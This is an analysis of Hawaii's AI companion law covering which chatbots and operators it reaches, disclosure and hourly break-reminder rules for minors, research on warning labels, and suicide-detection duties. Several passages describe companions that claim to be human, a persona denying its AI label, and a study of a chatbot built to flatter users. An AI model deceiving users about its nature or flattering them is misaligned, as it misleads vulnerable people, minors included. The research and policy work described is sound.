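**Character.AI** is the clearest case, since its characters include romantic partners, but the state would still need evidence of the second feature. Some of the remarks that witnesses repeated from the Hawaii girl's conversations were comments on her appearance, not questions. However, a persona that keeps pursuing a romance with a user is very likely to ask how the user feels, and investigators could confirm this by testing the service.

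Whether the act covers a **general assistant** depends mainly on the assistant's design. Google told the House that its protections for Gemini users under eighteen help prevent "the simulation of human-like relationships". If they work as described, the teenage version falls outside the definition. Google did not describe an equivalent limit for adults, so the adult version's status is less clear from its testimony. Gemini's features inside other products are easier to classify. For example, Google said in February that Gemini can summarize a long document in Google Docs, which involves no relationship.

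A user can instruct ChatGPT to act as a girlfriend, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI designed it for that purpose. That conclusion could change if OpenAI learned that many users did this and then tuned the model to do it better.

If a company builds **a companion persona** into its assistant, most of the doubt about design is gone. But the Act regulates "a system", so the company could argue that only the persona mode is an AI companion and that the Act does not apply to the rest of the product. That seems reasonable if the persona and the rest of the product have separate instructions and memories, and less so if the persona draws on everything the user has told the assistant.

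**My AI**, the chatbot inside Snapchat, remembers conversations across sessions, according to Tobin. He also said such tools are marketed as replacements for friends and children treat them as friends. If he is right, the marketing is evidence of design, but the children's behavior is much weaker evidence. He did not say whether My AI asks unprompted questions about feelings, and the state would probably lose unless it could show that it does. The Act does not contain the exemption he objected to, so Snapchat cannot rely on it.

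The Act can treat **tutoring and wellness bots** differently even when their software is similar. A tutoring bot may remember a student's mistakes and ask whether she is frustrated, but a long dialogue about algebra does not concern personal matters in the narrower sense. Many school tutoring bots might also fall outside the Act because companies offer them only to enrolled students, not to the public.

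A wellness bot that asks "How are you feeling today?" each morning, remembers the answers and discusses them has all three features. Its operator's best defense is that the bot is a tool, like a mood diary, and does not simulate a relationship. That defense is weaker if the bot has a name and a personality. Arguing that the bot simulates a counselor rather than a friend would not help, because counseling is also a human relationship.

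**A phone company's bot** talks with customers about bills and data plans, and no company designs it to simulate a relationship. It may still remember a customer and ask how satisfied she is, which is arguably an unprompted question about a feeling.

Video game characters are another borderline case. A character that discusses only the quest lacks the third feature, but one that remembers the player's divorce and asks about it could have all three. Tobey and colleagues note that other states exempt limited game features but Hawaii does not.

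### Who counts as an operator

An operator is "a person who develops and makes available an AI companion to the public". The Act sets no minimum for users or revenue, so a one-person startup can be an operator. It also does not require operators to be based in Hawaii.

In most cases one company both develops the companion and offers it to the public. But if a vendor builds a companion and licenses it only to a dating site, which offers it under its own brand, the Act, read literally, applies to neither company, because the vendor did not itself offer the companion to the public and the site did not develop it. HD3, the version before the conferees changed "or" to "and", would have covered the site and probably the vendor too.

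The state could argue that a site that writes the persona or decides what the companion remembers has helped to develop it. It could also argue that a vendor whose servers run every conversation makes the companion available through the site. The state could cite section 1-18 again, although the conferees' change would count against that argument. New York avoids the problem by defining an operator as anyone who "operates for or provides" a companion to a user, including subsidiaries and affiliates.

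*Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) describes all twelve state laws as regulating whichever organization makes the bot available to users, regardless of whose model it runs on. This is usually accurate, but Hawaii's wording covers an organization only if it also developed the companion.

An app store or search engine does not become an operator merely by providing access to a companion. This exclusion mattered more in the earlier drafts, under which making a companion available was enough to make a company an operator. Under the current definition, a store that develops nothing would not be an operator anyway. The exclusion does not cover a store owner's own products, so running the Play store would not exempt Google for a companion it had built.

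Subsection (g) protects the developer of an AI model from liability under the Act for violations by a system that a third party built to provide a companion. If a startup builds a companion on OpenAI's model, the startup is the operator and OpenAI is protected. The protection does not apply if OpenAI's own product meets the definition, because no third party built it. Subsection (g) does not affect liability under other laws.

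Companies may dispute how this rule applies to services on which users write their own characters, since a company could claim that the user is the third party who built the companion. But the user supplies only a description, while the company supplies the memory, the interface and the software that generates the replies, so on any ordinary reading the system is still the company's.

### Can small firms control other companies' models?

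Aidgentic, the automation agency that opposed the bill in February, argued that this division of responsibility is backwards. Coltrane Kubo, its chief operating officer, told senators that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the models and control their core safeguards. People can still circumvent those safeguards despite billions of dollars of investment. Kubo said a small firm building on such a model "has no technical capacity to guarantee" that the model will never produce harmful output. He compared the bill to holding a website builder liable for a flaw in the web browser, and predicted that local firms would close or move away.

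The Act rarely requires operators to guarantee a language model's output, which Kubo rightly says nobody can do. The crisis protocol requires "reasonable efforts", and the duties concerning sexual content and violence toward others require "reasonable measures". Other duties concern things the operator controls directly, such as disclosures, reward points and account tools.

The main exception is the rule that an operator may "not allow" a companion to produce outputs that discourage a minor from leaving. The rule has no reasonableness qualifier, so an operator could arguably violate it through a single bad reply from someone else's model. Kubo's objection is strongest here, although he made it before this rule existed.

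He also understated what a small firm can do. A firm that builds a companion writes the persona, decides what the software remembers and chooses the model. It can screen messages before they reach the model and replies before they reach the user. The comparison with a website builder also fails because the firm chooses its model, while a website builder does not choose the visitor's browser.

The Act still leaves a gap when a fault in a model causes harm that no reasonable operator could have prevented. The operator has met its duty and subsection (g) protects the model developer, so nobody is liable under the Act. Lawmakers could have given model developers a duty too, such as warning operators about known failures. Without such a duty, a small firm may have to find out through its own testing that an update has changed how the model responds to a distressed user.

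The final definition probably made much of this irrelevant to Aidgentic itself, which described its business as helping small and midsize companies adopt practical AI. Most bots of that kind would not be AI companions.

### Guests

The act defines a user as someone who "has or generates an account or profile to use an AI companion", so a person who opens a chat without an account or profile is not a user.

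To justify removing guests, Google argued that services can meet the requirements only for people who are logged in. That is plausible for duties that depend on age and for parental tools, which need an account. It is much less convincing for crisis referrals, since a service can respond to a message about suicide without knowing who wrote it. Google itself told the senators that it refers people who appear suicidal to crisis services "regardless of age".

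Guests still have some protection. The general duty to disclose that a companion is a machine depends on what a reasonable "person" would believe, and the word "user" does not appear in it. If a companion has both account holders and guests, the duty covers both. The crisis protocol, by contrast, applies to "user prompts". An operator would probably still run it for everyone, because building a separate version without it for guests would save little.

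A service with no accounts or profiles may not be an AI companion, because the definition requires a simulated relationship with a "user". It would also be hard for such a service to remember people between sessions. If it recognizes them by their devices, the state could argue that each visitor has a "profile", a word the Act does not define.

### The dispute over breadth

The conferees' narrow definition ended a dispute over whether the law should cover almost every chatbot, as HD2 and HD3 would have. CTIA, the wireless trade association, complained that HD2's definition included tools that "pose no material risk of harm to consumers". The technology trade group CCIA (2026) warned that the definition could also cover productivity tools, wellness applications, AI tutors, language apps and research tools. NetChoice had objected to an earlier draft on similar grounds, also citing medical triage,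 legal self-help and accessibility tools.

The complaint had merit, because a fluent billing assistant could have fallen within that wording, and its operator would have needed a suicide protocol and annual reports. But none of the three groups estimated the cost, and some of the duties would have been light. For example, an assistant that nobody could mistake for a human would not have needed the general disclosure.

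CTIA and CCIA wanted to restore HD1's exemptions, but NetChoice had already told lawmakers that two of them were unworkable. It said that the exemption for "a narrow and discrete topic" had no clear standard, and that the exemption for commercial products left companies serving both businesses and consumers unsure whether they qualified.

CCIA also misquoted the HD1 definition it wanted to restore. HD1 exempted voice-activated assistants on consumer devices, but CCIA's version also exempted "text-activated" ones. CTIA proposed the same wording. Under that wording, a company could have claimed an exemption for a general assistant that people type to on their phones.

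In its letter, CTIA praised HD1 for keeping the bill focused on companions and "general-purpose conversational AI services", and said that both presented documented risks. Its members mainly wanted their service bots exempted, and lawmakers could have exempted those bots while still covering ChatGPT and Gemini.

One argument for covering general assistants is that many people use them while in distress. Jai Jaisimha of the Transparency Coalition cited figures that OpenAI published in October 2025. About 1.2 million ChatGPT users, or 0.15%, had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. The same number showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot, and 560,000 showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures show that very large numbers of people in crisis talk to general assistants, but not that ChatGPT caused their distress.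 The percentages imply a user base of roughly 800 million, and many people in a group that size would be unwell in any case.

Jaisimha's warning that HD1 would exempt Gemini and Meta AI was less precise. It was a fair reading for Gemini in Google Docs or Meta AI in Instagram, which are features of other products, but not for a standalone Gemini app.

In testimony on 18 March, Tobin asked lawmakers to keep the broader definition and add a separate one for companion systems. Their core function is to create the illusion of an emotional bond, which he considered a distinct and greater risk. The conferees adopted a companion definition but dropped the broader one.

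His approach would have let lawmakers match each duty to the products that need it. Limits on discouraging users from leaving make most sense for products that simulate relationships. A crisis protocol is useful wherever people disclose suicidal thoughts, whether or not the chatbot has a persona or remembers earlier conversations. Because the Act uses one definition for every duty, it doesn't require a general assistant outside that definition to refer a suicidal user to a hotline.

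## Telling users that they are talking to a machine

The Act has two disclosure rules, one in subsection (a) for anyone who talks to an AI companion and a stricter one in subsection (b) for users whom the operator knows to be minors.

### The rule for everyone

Under subsection (a), an operator must give a "clear and conspicuous" notice that its companion is artificial intelligence and not human if the companion would lead a reasonable person to believe that they were talking to a human. Otherwise, the operator does not have to notify adults.

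The reasonable person is an imagined person of ordinary sense whose reaction the law uses in place of any particular user's. One user's belief that his companion is human does not trigger the duty if most people would have known it was a machine. An operator also cannot avoid the duty by pointing to one customer who was not fooled.

Whether subsection (a) requires a notice depends largely on where people meet the companion. If an app calls itself an AI girlfriend in the app store, anyone who downloads it knows what it is, and the subsection probably requires nothing more. If a dating site lists a companion it built among real members, with a photograph and a hometown, the site clearly must give visitors a notice. A companion that appears between two school friends in a messaging app's contact list is harder to classify. A court would probably look at its name, its picture and any label beside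 it.

A companion's own statements can also affect whether a reasonable person would believe it is human. Common Sense Media's testers found that companions often claimed to be real. A single claim might not persuade a reasonable person who had knowingly downloaded an AI app, but repeated claims over weeks that a human employee was typing the replies might.

The Hawaii State Legislature did not define "clear and conspicuous" or specify when the notice must appear. A court would almost certainly accept a banner above the chat and reject a sentence deep in the terms of service, but it could accept or reject small gray text under the message box. The Act also requires only "a" notification, so one notice at sign-up might be enough for a relationship that lasts for months. Many operators will probably find it simplest to label every companion permanently, since that costs very little and saves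 them from guessing how a court would rule.

Subsection (a) refers to a reasonable person and makes no allowance for age, though a twelve-year-old may believe a persona that an adult would see through. The Hawaii girl whose screenshots prompted the bill had apparently registered on Character.AI as an adult. If the operator believed she was one, subsection (a) would have been the only disclosure rule that applied to her, and it might not have required any disclosure because the service has "AI" in its name.

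### The rule for known minors

Under subsection (b), the operator first asks whether it knows, or is reasonably certain, that a user is under eighteen. (How an operator comes to know this is a separate problem, which affects all the duties to minors.) If the answer is yes, it must always disclose that the user is interacting with artificial intelligence, and it can choose between two ways of doing so:

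- a "persistent visible disclaimer"
- a notice at the start of each session, and another at least once an hour during a continuous interaction

In the hourly notice, the operator must remind the user to take a break and say that the conversation is artificially generated and not with a human. In the permanent disclaimer, the operator only has to say that the user is interacting with artificial intelligence. The Act joins the two options with "or", so an operator that displays the disclaimer never has to suggest a break.

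The Hawaii State Legislature gave a different impression in its conference report, where it described the change as language that "requires" disclosures to minors at least once an hour and did not mention the disclaimer. Imua Alliance had made a similar assumption in April, when it listed break reminders for minors among the bill's requirements in its testimony for the same hearing as the Hawaii Department of the Attorney General's. Courts sometimes consult committee reports when a statute is ambiguous, but the "or" in subsection (b) is unambiguous.

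Suppose a 15-year-old gives her real age when she signs up, opens her AI companion at 7:00 p.m. and chats without a pause until 10:30. The table shows the minimum that each option requires.

| Time | Permanent disclaimer | Timed notices |
|---|---|---|
| 7:00 | The disclaimer is on screen | Opening notice that she is interacting with AI |
| By 8:00 | No change | First hourly notice, with a break reminder |
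| By 9:00 | No change | Second hourly notice, with a break reminder |
| By 10:00 | No change | Third hourly notice, with a break reminder |
| Total at 10:30 | One disclaimer, no break reminders | Four notices, three break reminders |

The House's last draft set a three-hour interval, so the timed option would have given her only one break reminder, at 10:00. The conferees' change tripled the number of reminders for a session of this length, but only if the operator chooses timed notices. A company that earns more when users stay longer has a reason to prefer the disclaimer, which doesn't interrupt the chat or remind users to take a break.

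The timed option's phrase "at least once per hour" most naturally means that no more than sixty minutes may pass between notices. An operator could argue that it means one notice in each hour of the session, which would allow a session that began at 7:00 to have notices at 7:01 and 8:59. That argument would probably fail because this reading would defeat the purpose of an hourly reminder.

The Act also doesn't define "session" or "continuous." If the girl closes the app at 7:50 and reopens it at 8:00, the operator could treat this as a new session, show the opening notice again and restart the clock. She could then chat all evening without a break reminder by pausing briefly every fifty minutes. The operator could instead count the session as continuous until she had been away for, say, half an hour, which would fit the aim of the rule better.

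The Act requires the disclaimer to be both persistent and conspicuous. A line at the top of a conversation is not persistent if it scrolls out of view after a few messages, and a faint footer may stay on screen without being conspicuous. If a companion sends a question that appears on the girl's locked phone, she sees the persona's name and words but not the disclaimer inside the chat. The Act does not specify whether the operator must label that message as well.

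Subsection (b) also does not stop the persona from contradicting the notice. If a chatbot is labeled "AI" but its character writes "ignore that, I'm real", the operator has still displayed the label. The state could reasonably argue that a disclosure is no longer clear when the product denies it, but the legislature weakened that argument by removing the House's broader limits on human-like claims to minors.

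### Companions that only speak

A voice-only companion, such as one inside a stuffed toy or a smart speaker, doesn't fit this wording well because it has no screen on which to show a "visible" disclaimer. The manufacturer could print a disclaimer on the toy, which would be persistent and visible in daylight, but it may not be conspicuous to a child who talks to the toy in bed at night.

Timed notices suit screenless companions better than the disclaimer does. The Act describes the hourly notice as "appearing", which suggests a screen, but it uses "visible" only for the disclaimer. That difference suggests that a spoken notice is enough. If a court required both options to be visual, an operator could not lawfully offer a screenless companion to a known minor, and nothing in the Act suggests that legislators wanted such a ban.

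Oddly, the operator of a voice-only companion may in practice have to give minors hourly break reminders, while the operator of a text companion can avoid them. The rule is even harder to apply to apps with both modes, because during a voice call the phone may be in the user's pocket, where the user cannot see a disclaimer on the screen. A cautious operator would add spoken notices to its voice mode.

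There is some reason to be careful with voice. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the human tendency to see human qualities in machines, notes that OpenAI has acknowledged that a natural-sounding voice can increase emotional reliance. The experimental evidence is more mixed. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, 2025) reports a four-week randomized experiment in which 981 people used a chatbot by text, in a neutral voice or in an engaging voice. At first, voice seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank at high levels of use, especially with the neutral voice.

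### Does a label change what people feel or do?

Hawaii's Office of Wellness and Resilience told the House in April that mandatory disclosure was one of the bill's "evidence-based provisions". How well the evidence supports disclosure depends on whether it is meant to correct a user's false belief that the companion is human or to weaken the attachment of a user who already knows it isn't.

The best evidence on false belief comes from Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026), in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*. They ran two randomized studies with 492 German university students. The second used data from 334 of them to test the effect of labeling a conversation partner as human or AI. Each student spent about fifteen minutes exchanging answers to personal questions with an unseen partner, whose answers were prepared in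 advance, some by people and some by a language model. The researchers told half the students that the partner was human and half that it was an AI, regardless of who or what had written the answers.

Afterward, students rated their closeness to the partner by choosing one of nine pictures of overlapping circles. The average was 4.17 for partners labeled human and 3.72 for partners labeled AI, a gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. Students also wrote about 198 words to partners labeled human and 182 to partners labeled AI. They still grew closer to partners labeled AI during the exchange, by about one point on the scale, compared with 1.2 points for partners labeled human.

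Subsection (a) deals with this situation, because students who were not given the AI label believed their partner was human. The study suggests that an honest label modestly reduces closeness without preventing it. However, the students were healthy adults who answered set questions once and had no months-long relationship with a companion app.

The results are weaker for people who already know that they are using a chatbot. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested almost exactly the kind of permanent disclaimer that the Act allows. In their experiment, 2,610 adults discussed a real personal conflict with a chatbot that the researchers had instructed to take the user's side. Some saw no label, while others saw a banner above the whole conversation that read "This chatbot is AI, not human".

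The banner had no detectable effect on trust, perceived objectivity, feelings of being understood or willingness to use the chatbot again, with all differences below 0.08 standard deviations. It also had no detectable effect on whether people thought they were in the right or intended to repair the conflict. The study had enough participants to detect an effect as small as 0.15 standard deviations, so a large effect in this setting is very unlikely.

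They also tested stronger banners, which warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. These reduced trust and willingness to return by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations, but users felt just as understood and were no less swayed by the chatbot's flattery. Warning users about the chatbot's behavior therefore had slightly more effect than telling them it was a machine, but the Act requires only the latter.

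Both experiments tested text labels on adults, and neither used a commercial companion. The case for relying on research about labels on social media posts is even weaker. Ibrahim and colleagues noted that fact-checking labels can make people less likely to believe and share false content. But those labels dispute claims about the world, and people may have more trouble discounting flattery, which affects how they see themselves.

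There is less evidence about children. *I am here for you* (Kim, Xie and Yang, 2025) studied 284 pairs of parents and children aged 11 to 15, who read two short conversations in which a student told a chatbot about being ignored in a group project. In one, the chatbot was warm and told the student "I've got your back". In the other, it was supportive but more formal, and mentioned that AI does not experience feelings. On five-point scales, the children rated the warm chatbot higher for emotional closeness (3.62 against 2.83) and human-likeness (4.03 against 3.30).

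These gaps are large, but disclosure isn't the only possible cause, because the second chatbot also avoided the first person, expressed no affection and referred to what "many students" feel. This change in tone may account for most of the difference. The children also read conversations rather than having their own. If tone matters most, adding a label to an affectionate persona will achieve much less than changing the persona would.

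The formal chatbot also corrected the mistaken belief that a companion has feelings. A child can accept that a companion is an AI and still believe that it loves her. This worried Hawaii's legislators, but the Act does not require notices to mention feelings. New York requires a notice that the companion "is unable to feel human emotion". More pointed wording might work better, but courts could also scrutinize it more closely under the First Amendment.

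None of these three experiments measured whether a label prevented self-harm or any other serious injury, so the support for disclosure as a safety measure is weak. The argument that disclosure is honest, because it lets people know what they are dealing with, does not depend on such evidence.

### Break reminders and time spent

None of the three experiments tested a reminder to take a break either. The idea appears in research on companions mainly as a design proposal. *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions* (2025) suggests pausing the conversation after a certain time or number of messages and advising the user to do something else, such as take a walk or call a friend. It also suggests more frequent prompts for people whose use is escalating. These measures would be more demanding than Hawaii's rule, which requires a reminder but no pause, and lets the user dismiss the reminder.

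Hourly reminders depend on session length, which may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a survey of young adults who use AI chatbots, found that how often people used a chatbot and how their use had changed over time seemed to be better signs of dependence than session length. A teenager who opens a companion thirty times a day for five minutes each time never reaches the one-hour mark. If the companion's operator uses timed notices, she sees thirty opening notices and no break reminders. A teenager who uses it for one long session every Sunday gets several reminders, though she may need them less.

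Total time does seem to matter. In Fang's four-week experiment, people who used the chatbot more each day were also lonelier and more dependent on it, and socialized less with other people. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonelier people may simply have used it more. Even if heavy use is harmful, a reminder might not reduce it.

### Can reminders hurt isolated users?

Linnea Laestadius, who studies public health, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media, argued in a February 2026 opinion paper that such reminders could do harm. UW-Milwaukee summarized the paper in *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo observed that people in relationships with chatbots generally know what they are talking to and become attached anyway. *Digital Companionship* (2025) supports this, describing users who feel the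 full emotional weight of a relationship without accepting the companion as a conscious being.

They added that people often confide in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge or gossip. Confiding tends to strengthen attachment, so a reminder that the listener is a machine might encourage the dependence it is supposed to prevent. According to WUWM (2026), a public radio station in Milwaukee, the two also warned that these confidences lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

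They were also concerned that a notice could distress lonely users who draw comfort from a companion and are sad that it isn't real. *Negotiating Digital Identities with AI Companions* (2026), an analysis of posts by Character.AI users, also found that a chatbot's artificial nature could be a source of pain. Campos-Castillo suggested that, in the most extreme case, a user might think of suicide as a way to join the companion in its own reality. She said that one young person who died had expressed a wish like this in a final message. In an interview for Higley's *How to signal chatbots aren't human — without emotional harm* (2026), she added that two teenagers who died had repeatedly written "I will shift" in their notebooks, a phrase from an online community interested in moving to alternate realities. She acknowledged that it was unclear whether this interest had led to their chatbot use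 or whether outside stress had caused both.

The claim that many users already know they are talking to a machine is the best supported part of this argument, and it fits the banner experiment. The claim about confiding is more doubtful. In the study by Kleinert and colleagues, students who believed they were writing to an AI wrote less overall than those who believed they were writing to a human, but used almost exactly the same proportion of self-disclosing language. The students saw one label at the start of a structured exchange, so the result doesn't settle what repeated reminders do in a real relationship. The link to suicide is speculative. A user's wish to join a companion is a serious warning sign, but it doesn't show that a reminder caused or worsened the wish.

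Other researchers are more favorable to reminders, although they were not replying to the paper. In the University of British Columbia's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*, the university's researchers said that reminders inside the chat could help, and one said that some users don't know that chatbots are not real. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* suggests that chatbots could periodically break character to remind users, but concedes that people may keep responding to a machine as if it were human even when they know it isn't. The two sides may partly be describing different people, since a reminder can inform a confused twelve-year-old but be useless or painful to a lonely seventeen-year-old who already knows the chatbot is a machine.

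Laestadius and Campos-Castillo wanted research into when to send reminders and when to pause them, particularly in emotionally intense conversations. The Act does not provide for pauses. If the 15-year-old last saw a notice at 9:00 p.m. and writes at 9:55 that nobody else listens to her, the next notice is due within five minutes. The operator can word it more gently, and can send it early because the Act sets only a minimum frequency. A permanent disclaimer would avoid the interruption, so that option may be safer for her at that moment, even though it omits break reminders.

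The State Council on Mental Health, which advises Hawaii on mental health services, raised a related difficulty in its testimony for the April hearing. The council said that a young person may understand at first that they are talking to a chatbot, but their judgment may change as suicidal thoughts worsen. The difference between a machine and a person may then "become less meaningful" to someone who simply wants a response.

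The Council still considered clear disclosure an important safeguard, particularly for young people. Its reasoning gives some support to repeating the notice, since a user who understood it at first may not have it in mind months later, when they are distressed. But it also implies that disclosure will probably not help a girl in crisis who no longer cares whether a person or a machine is answering. Her safety depends much more on what the companion says in reply.

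## Responding to suicide, self-harm and violence

Subsection (c) of the Act imposes five duties that protect users of every age. These duties apply even if the operator knows nothing about the user, so they would have covered the Hawaii girl who apparently registered on Character.AI as an adult. The legislature made some duties absolute and qualified others with the word "reasonable".

| Duty | What the operator must do | Standard |
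|---|---|---|
| (c)(1) | Adopt a protocol for responding to messages about suicidal ideation or self-harm, including crisis referral | Absolute for having a protocol, "reasonable efforts" for the referral |
| (c)(2) | Use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal ideation and the risk of self-harm | Absolute |
| (c)(3) | Not cause or program the companion to indicate that it is designed to provide professional mental or behavioral health care | Absolute |
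| (c)(4) | Prevent the companion from passing as human while a user is seeking or receiving crisis help | Reasonable measures |
| (c)(5) | Prevent the companion from encouraging the user to seriously injure someone else | Reasonable measures |

An operator without a protocol violates the Act even if no user is harmed, but one that made reasonable efforts probably doesn't violate it just because its software misses one message.

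Subsection (c) has no express rule against a companion encouraging a user's own suicide. The rule on violence covers only injury to "another person", and the protocol concerns how the companion responds to what users write. The Senate committees deleted the January bill's separate protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content. Operators must still describe such a protocol in their annual reports, which implies that legislators expected them to have one. The state could also argue that encouraging suicide is an unfair practice under section 480-2 itself. Both arguments are plausible, but neither would be needed if legislators had added a sentence to subsection (c) prohibiting such encouragement.

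### How a system handles one message

Suppose a man writes to his AI companion, "I just want to fall asleep and not wake up." No company's published description covers every step that might follow, but several together give a fair picture. Most of them concern general assistants rather than companions.

The software first passes the message to a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for particular content. Anthropic, which makes the assistant Claude, uses one that flags possible suicidal ideation and also fiction centered on suicide or self-harm. The man doesn't use the word "suicide", so a keyword filter could miss his message. A classifier is more likely to catch it, but acts only if its estimate of severity passes a threshold. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards had sometimes failed because a classifier underestimated severity,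 and said it was adjusting the thresholds.

The system may then assign a risk level. Eisenberg and Pienaar set out four levels in *Suicidal ideation & self harm detection in conversational AI*, a compliance guide from the crisis support company ThroughLine. The man has expressed a wish to be dead but no plan, so this message alone would probably not put him at the highest level. Earlier conversations might change that. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes about earlier warning signs that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern.

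Inflection AI's *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025), which the company wrote to comply with California's companion chatbot law, describes how its chatbot Pi responds to users in distress. Pi acknowledges the user's distress, encourages them to seek support and directs them to local crisis services. In some cases it also pauses the conversation. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer from the nonprofit Partnership on AI, reports that Google's Gemini has taken a more restrictive approach. When Gemini's filters rate a message as very likely to concern suicide or self-harm, it shows crisis resources without continuing the conversation.

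The referral can also appear outside the reply. Anthropic's published protocol describes a banner listing services for the user's region, which in the United States include the 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline and Crisis Text Line. Anthropic's *Crisis helpline support in Claude* describes a second option, a short personal safety plan that the user writes for when suicidal thoughts arise.

A few systems involve another person. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult name a friend or relative as a contact. If automated monitoring detects a serious concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact. Trained staff then review the situation, usually aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the company sends the contact a brief notice that contains none of the chat.

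Of these steps, the Act requires only the measurement and reasonable efforts to make a referral. It does not require risk levels, human review or a call to anyone, nor does it specify whether the companion itself must make the referral. A banner beside the chat probably counts as "a response", but a voice-only companion would have to give the referral aloud.

### What counts as an evidence-based method

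The Act does not define "evidence-based methods", name one or direct any agency to do so. An obvious candidate is the Columbia Suicide Severity Rating Scale, a set of questions that clinicians use to assess suicidal thoughts and behavior. It grades suicidal thoughts on five levels. The lowest is a wish to be dead, where the man's message would fall, and the second is a general thought of killing oneself. The third adds a possible method, the fourth some intention to act, and the fifth a specific plan with intent.

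A clinician using the scale asks questions and can follow up on the answers, but a classifier has only what the user wrote, which may be a joke, a song lyric or a line for a character in a role-play. It also lacks most of the person's history. Saltz and Leibowicz note that past suicide attempts and self-harm are the most reliable indicators of future risk, and that most AI systems have no access to information about either.

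The Act asks operators to measure both suicidal ideation, which is a present state that a person can report, and the risk of self-harm, which is a prediction. Even clinicians predict that risk badly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention center, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, only three or four will die by suicide in the next couple of years.

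A companion could ask the Columbia questions itself, which would be closer to the clinical procedure. But people may answer a fictional girlfriend differently from a nurse, so evidence that the scale works in a clinic may not apply to companions.

Researchers have tested related methods, mostly on artificial material or small groups:

- Holley, Daly and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative Pretrained Transformer (GPT) models for suicide risk assessment*, used 125 synthetic journal entries.
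- Clinicians in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) rated chatbots' conversations with simulated users, whose risk they classed as none, low, high or imminent. This helps to validate a test of chatbots, which is different from validating a measure of a real person's risk.
- The review *Effectiveness of Chatbots in Mental Health Screening and Assessment* includes a 2024 study of diary entries by 91 real people. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 reached about 90% accuracy, but its task was to screen for depression.

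In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, an article for the Future of Privacy Forum, Hanson reported knowing of no scalable, highly accurate or universally validated way to predict suicide or self-harm outside strict clinical settings. Detection is particularly weak for indirect statements. In one test Hanson describes, when a user mentioned wondering about death lately, the chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and offered no crisis resources.

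A court would probably interpret "evidence-based" in a way that companies can satisfy, such as requiring a method supported by published research and tested by the operator on realistic messages. Requiring validation on real companion conversations might put every operator in violation. The law firm ZwillGen reads the same phrase in California's law as suggesting that simple keyword filtering will not be enough, and that seems right for Hawaii too.

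Anthropic's protocol shows how loosely a company can use the term "evidence-based". Under the heading "Evidence-based Methods", it cites in-house expertise, outside consultation, unnamed "evidence-based frameworks" and best practices. The protocol gives no error rates. A Hawaii regulator could reasonably ask an operator for more, starting with how many suicidal messages its classifier misses.

Better measurement also reduces users' privacy, because operators must analyze and retain intimate conversations. Hanson notes that some states' laws restrict even software-generated conclusions about a person's mental state. The Act has no comparable limits because the House removed the bill's data rules in March.

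### Why most flags can be wrong

Suicidal crises are rare among a chatbot's users, so even a very accurate detector will flag many people who are not in crisis. In a hypothetical example, 1,500 of 1,000,000 users (0.15%) are at risk. The detector has a sensitivity of 90%, so it flags 90% of those at risk. Its specificity is 99%, so it wrongly flags 1% of everyone else.

| | At risk | Not at risk | Total |
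|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,350 | 9,985 | 11,335 |
| Not flagged | 150 | 988,515 | 988,665 |
| Total | 1,500 | 998,500 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 of the 11,335 flags are right, or about 12%. The detector also misses 150 people who are at risk.

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the source of the figures that Jaisimha cited to lawmakers. It counts only people who show explicit signs, not those who hint at their thoughts, so it is not quite the share of users at risk. It also depends on OpenAI's own detection methods, and the company warned that the estimate might change significantly.

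Companion apps may attract more people in distress. If 1.5% of users were at risk, about 58% of the same detector's flags would be correct. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal ideation or intent. At that rate, only about 4% of flags would be correct if the detector judged single messages instead of users.

A good result on a small dataset can be misleading. In an older test described in the review *Evaluating of BERT-based and Large Language Mod for Suicide Detection*, GPT-3.5 caught every suicidal post in a collection from online forums, and 57% of the posts it flagged were suicidal. Its overall accuracy of 88% implies that roughly one post in six was suicidal, far more than in ordinary use. With the same error rates among the million users above, only about 1% of flags would be correct.

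Whether this matters depends on what the operator does with a flag. If it shows a helpline number, 9,985 people see a banner they don't need, a minor inconvenience given that the banner also reaches 1,350 people who might need it. If the operator alerts a relative or shuts down the chat, the same error rate is much harder to defend. A sensible operator would therefore use a low threshold for referrals and a much higher one for anything intrusive.

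### How chatbots respond in tests

In 2025, McBain and colleagues put 30 suicide-related questions, which experts had sorted by risk, to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times each, collecting 9,000 responses. The review *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?* considers this experiment the most rigorous of the four studies it compared on risk assessment. ChatGPT and Claude always answered the very-low-risk questions directly, and all three chatbots declined the very-high-risk ones. Across the four studies, chatbots did worst at the risk levels in between. In a study of veterans' cases, they underrated the risk in the most acute cases and overrated it in the least acute.

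In *Competency of Large Language Models in Evaluating Appropriate Responses to Suicidal Ideation*, the same team asked the three models to rate 48 replies that a helper might give to someone expressing suicidal thoughts. The models' ratings closely tracked those of expert suicidologists but were too high. ChatGPT scored 40 of the 48 replies higher than the experts did. This is a reason to be cautious when operators or researchers rely on a language model to judge whether a reply was safe.

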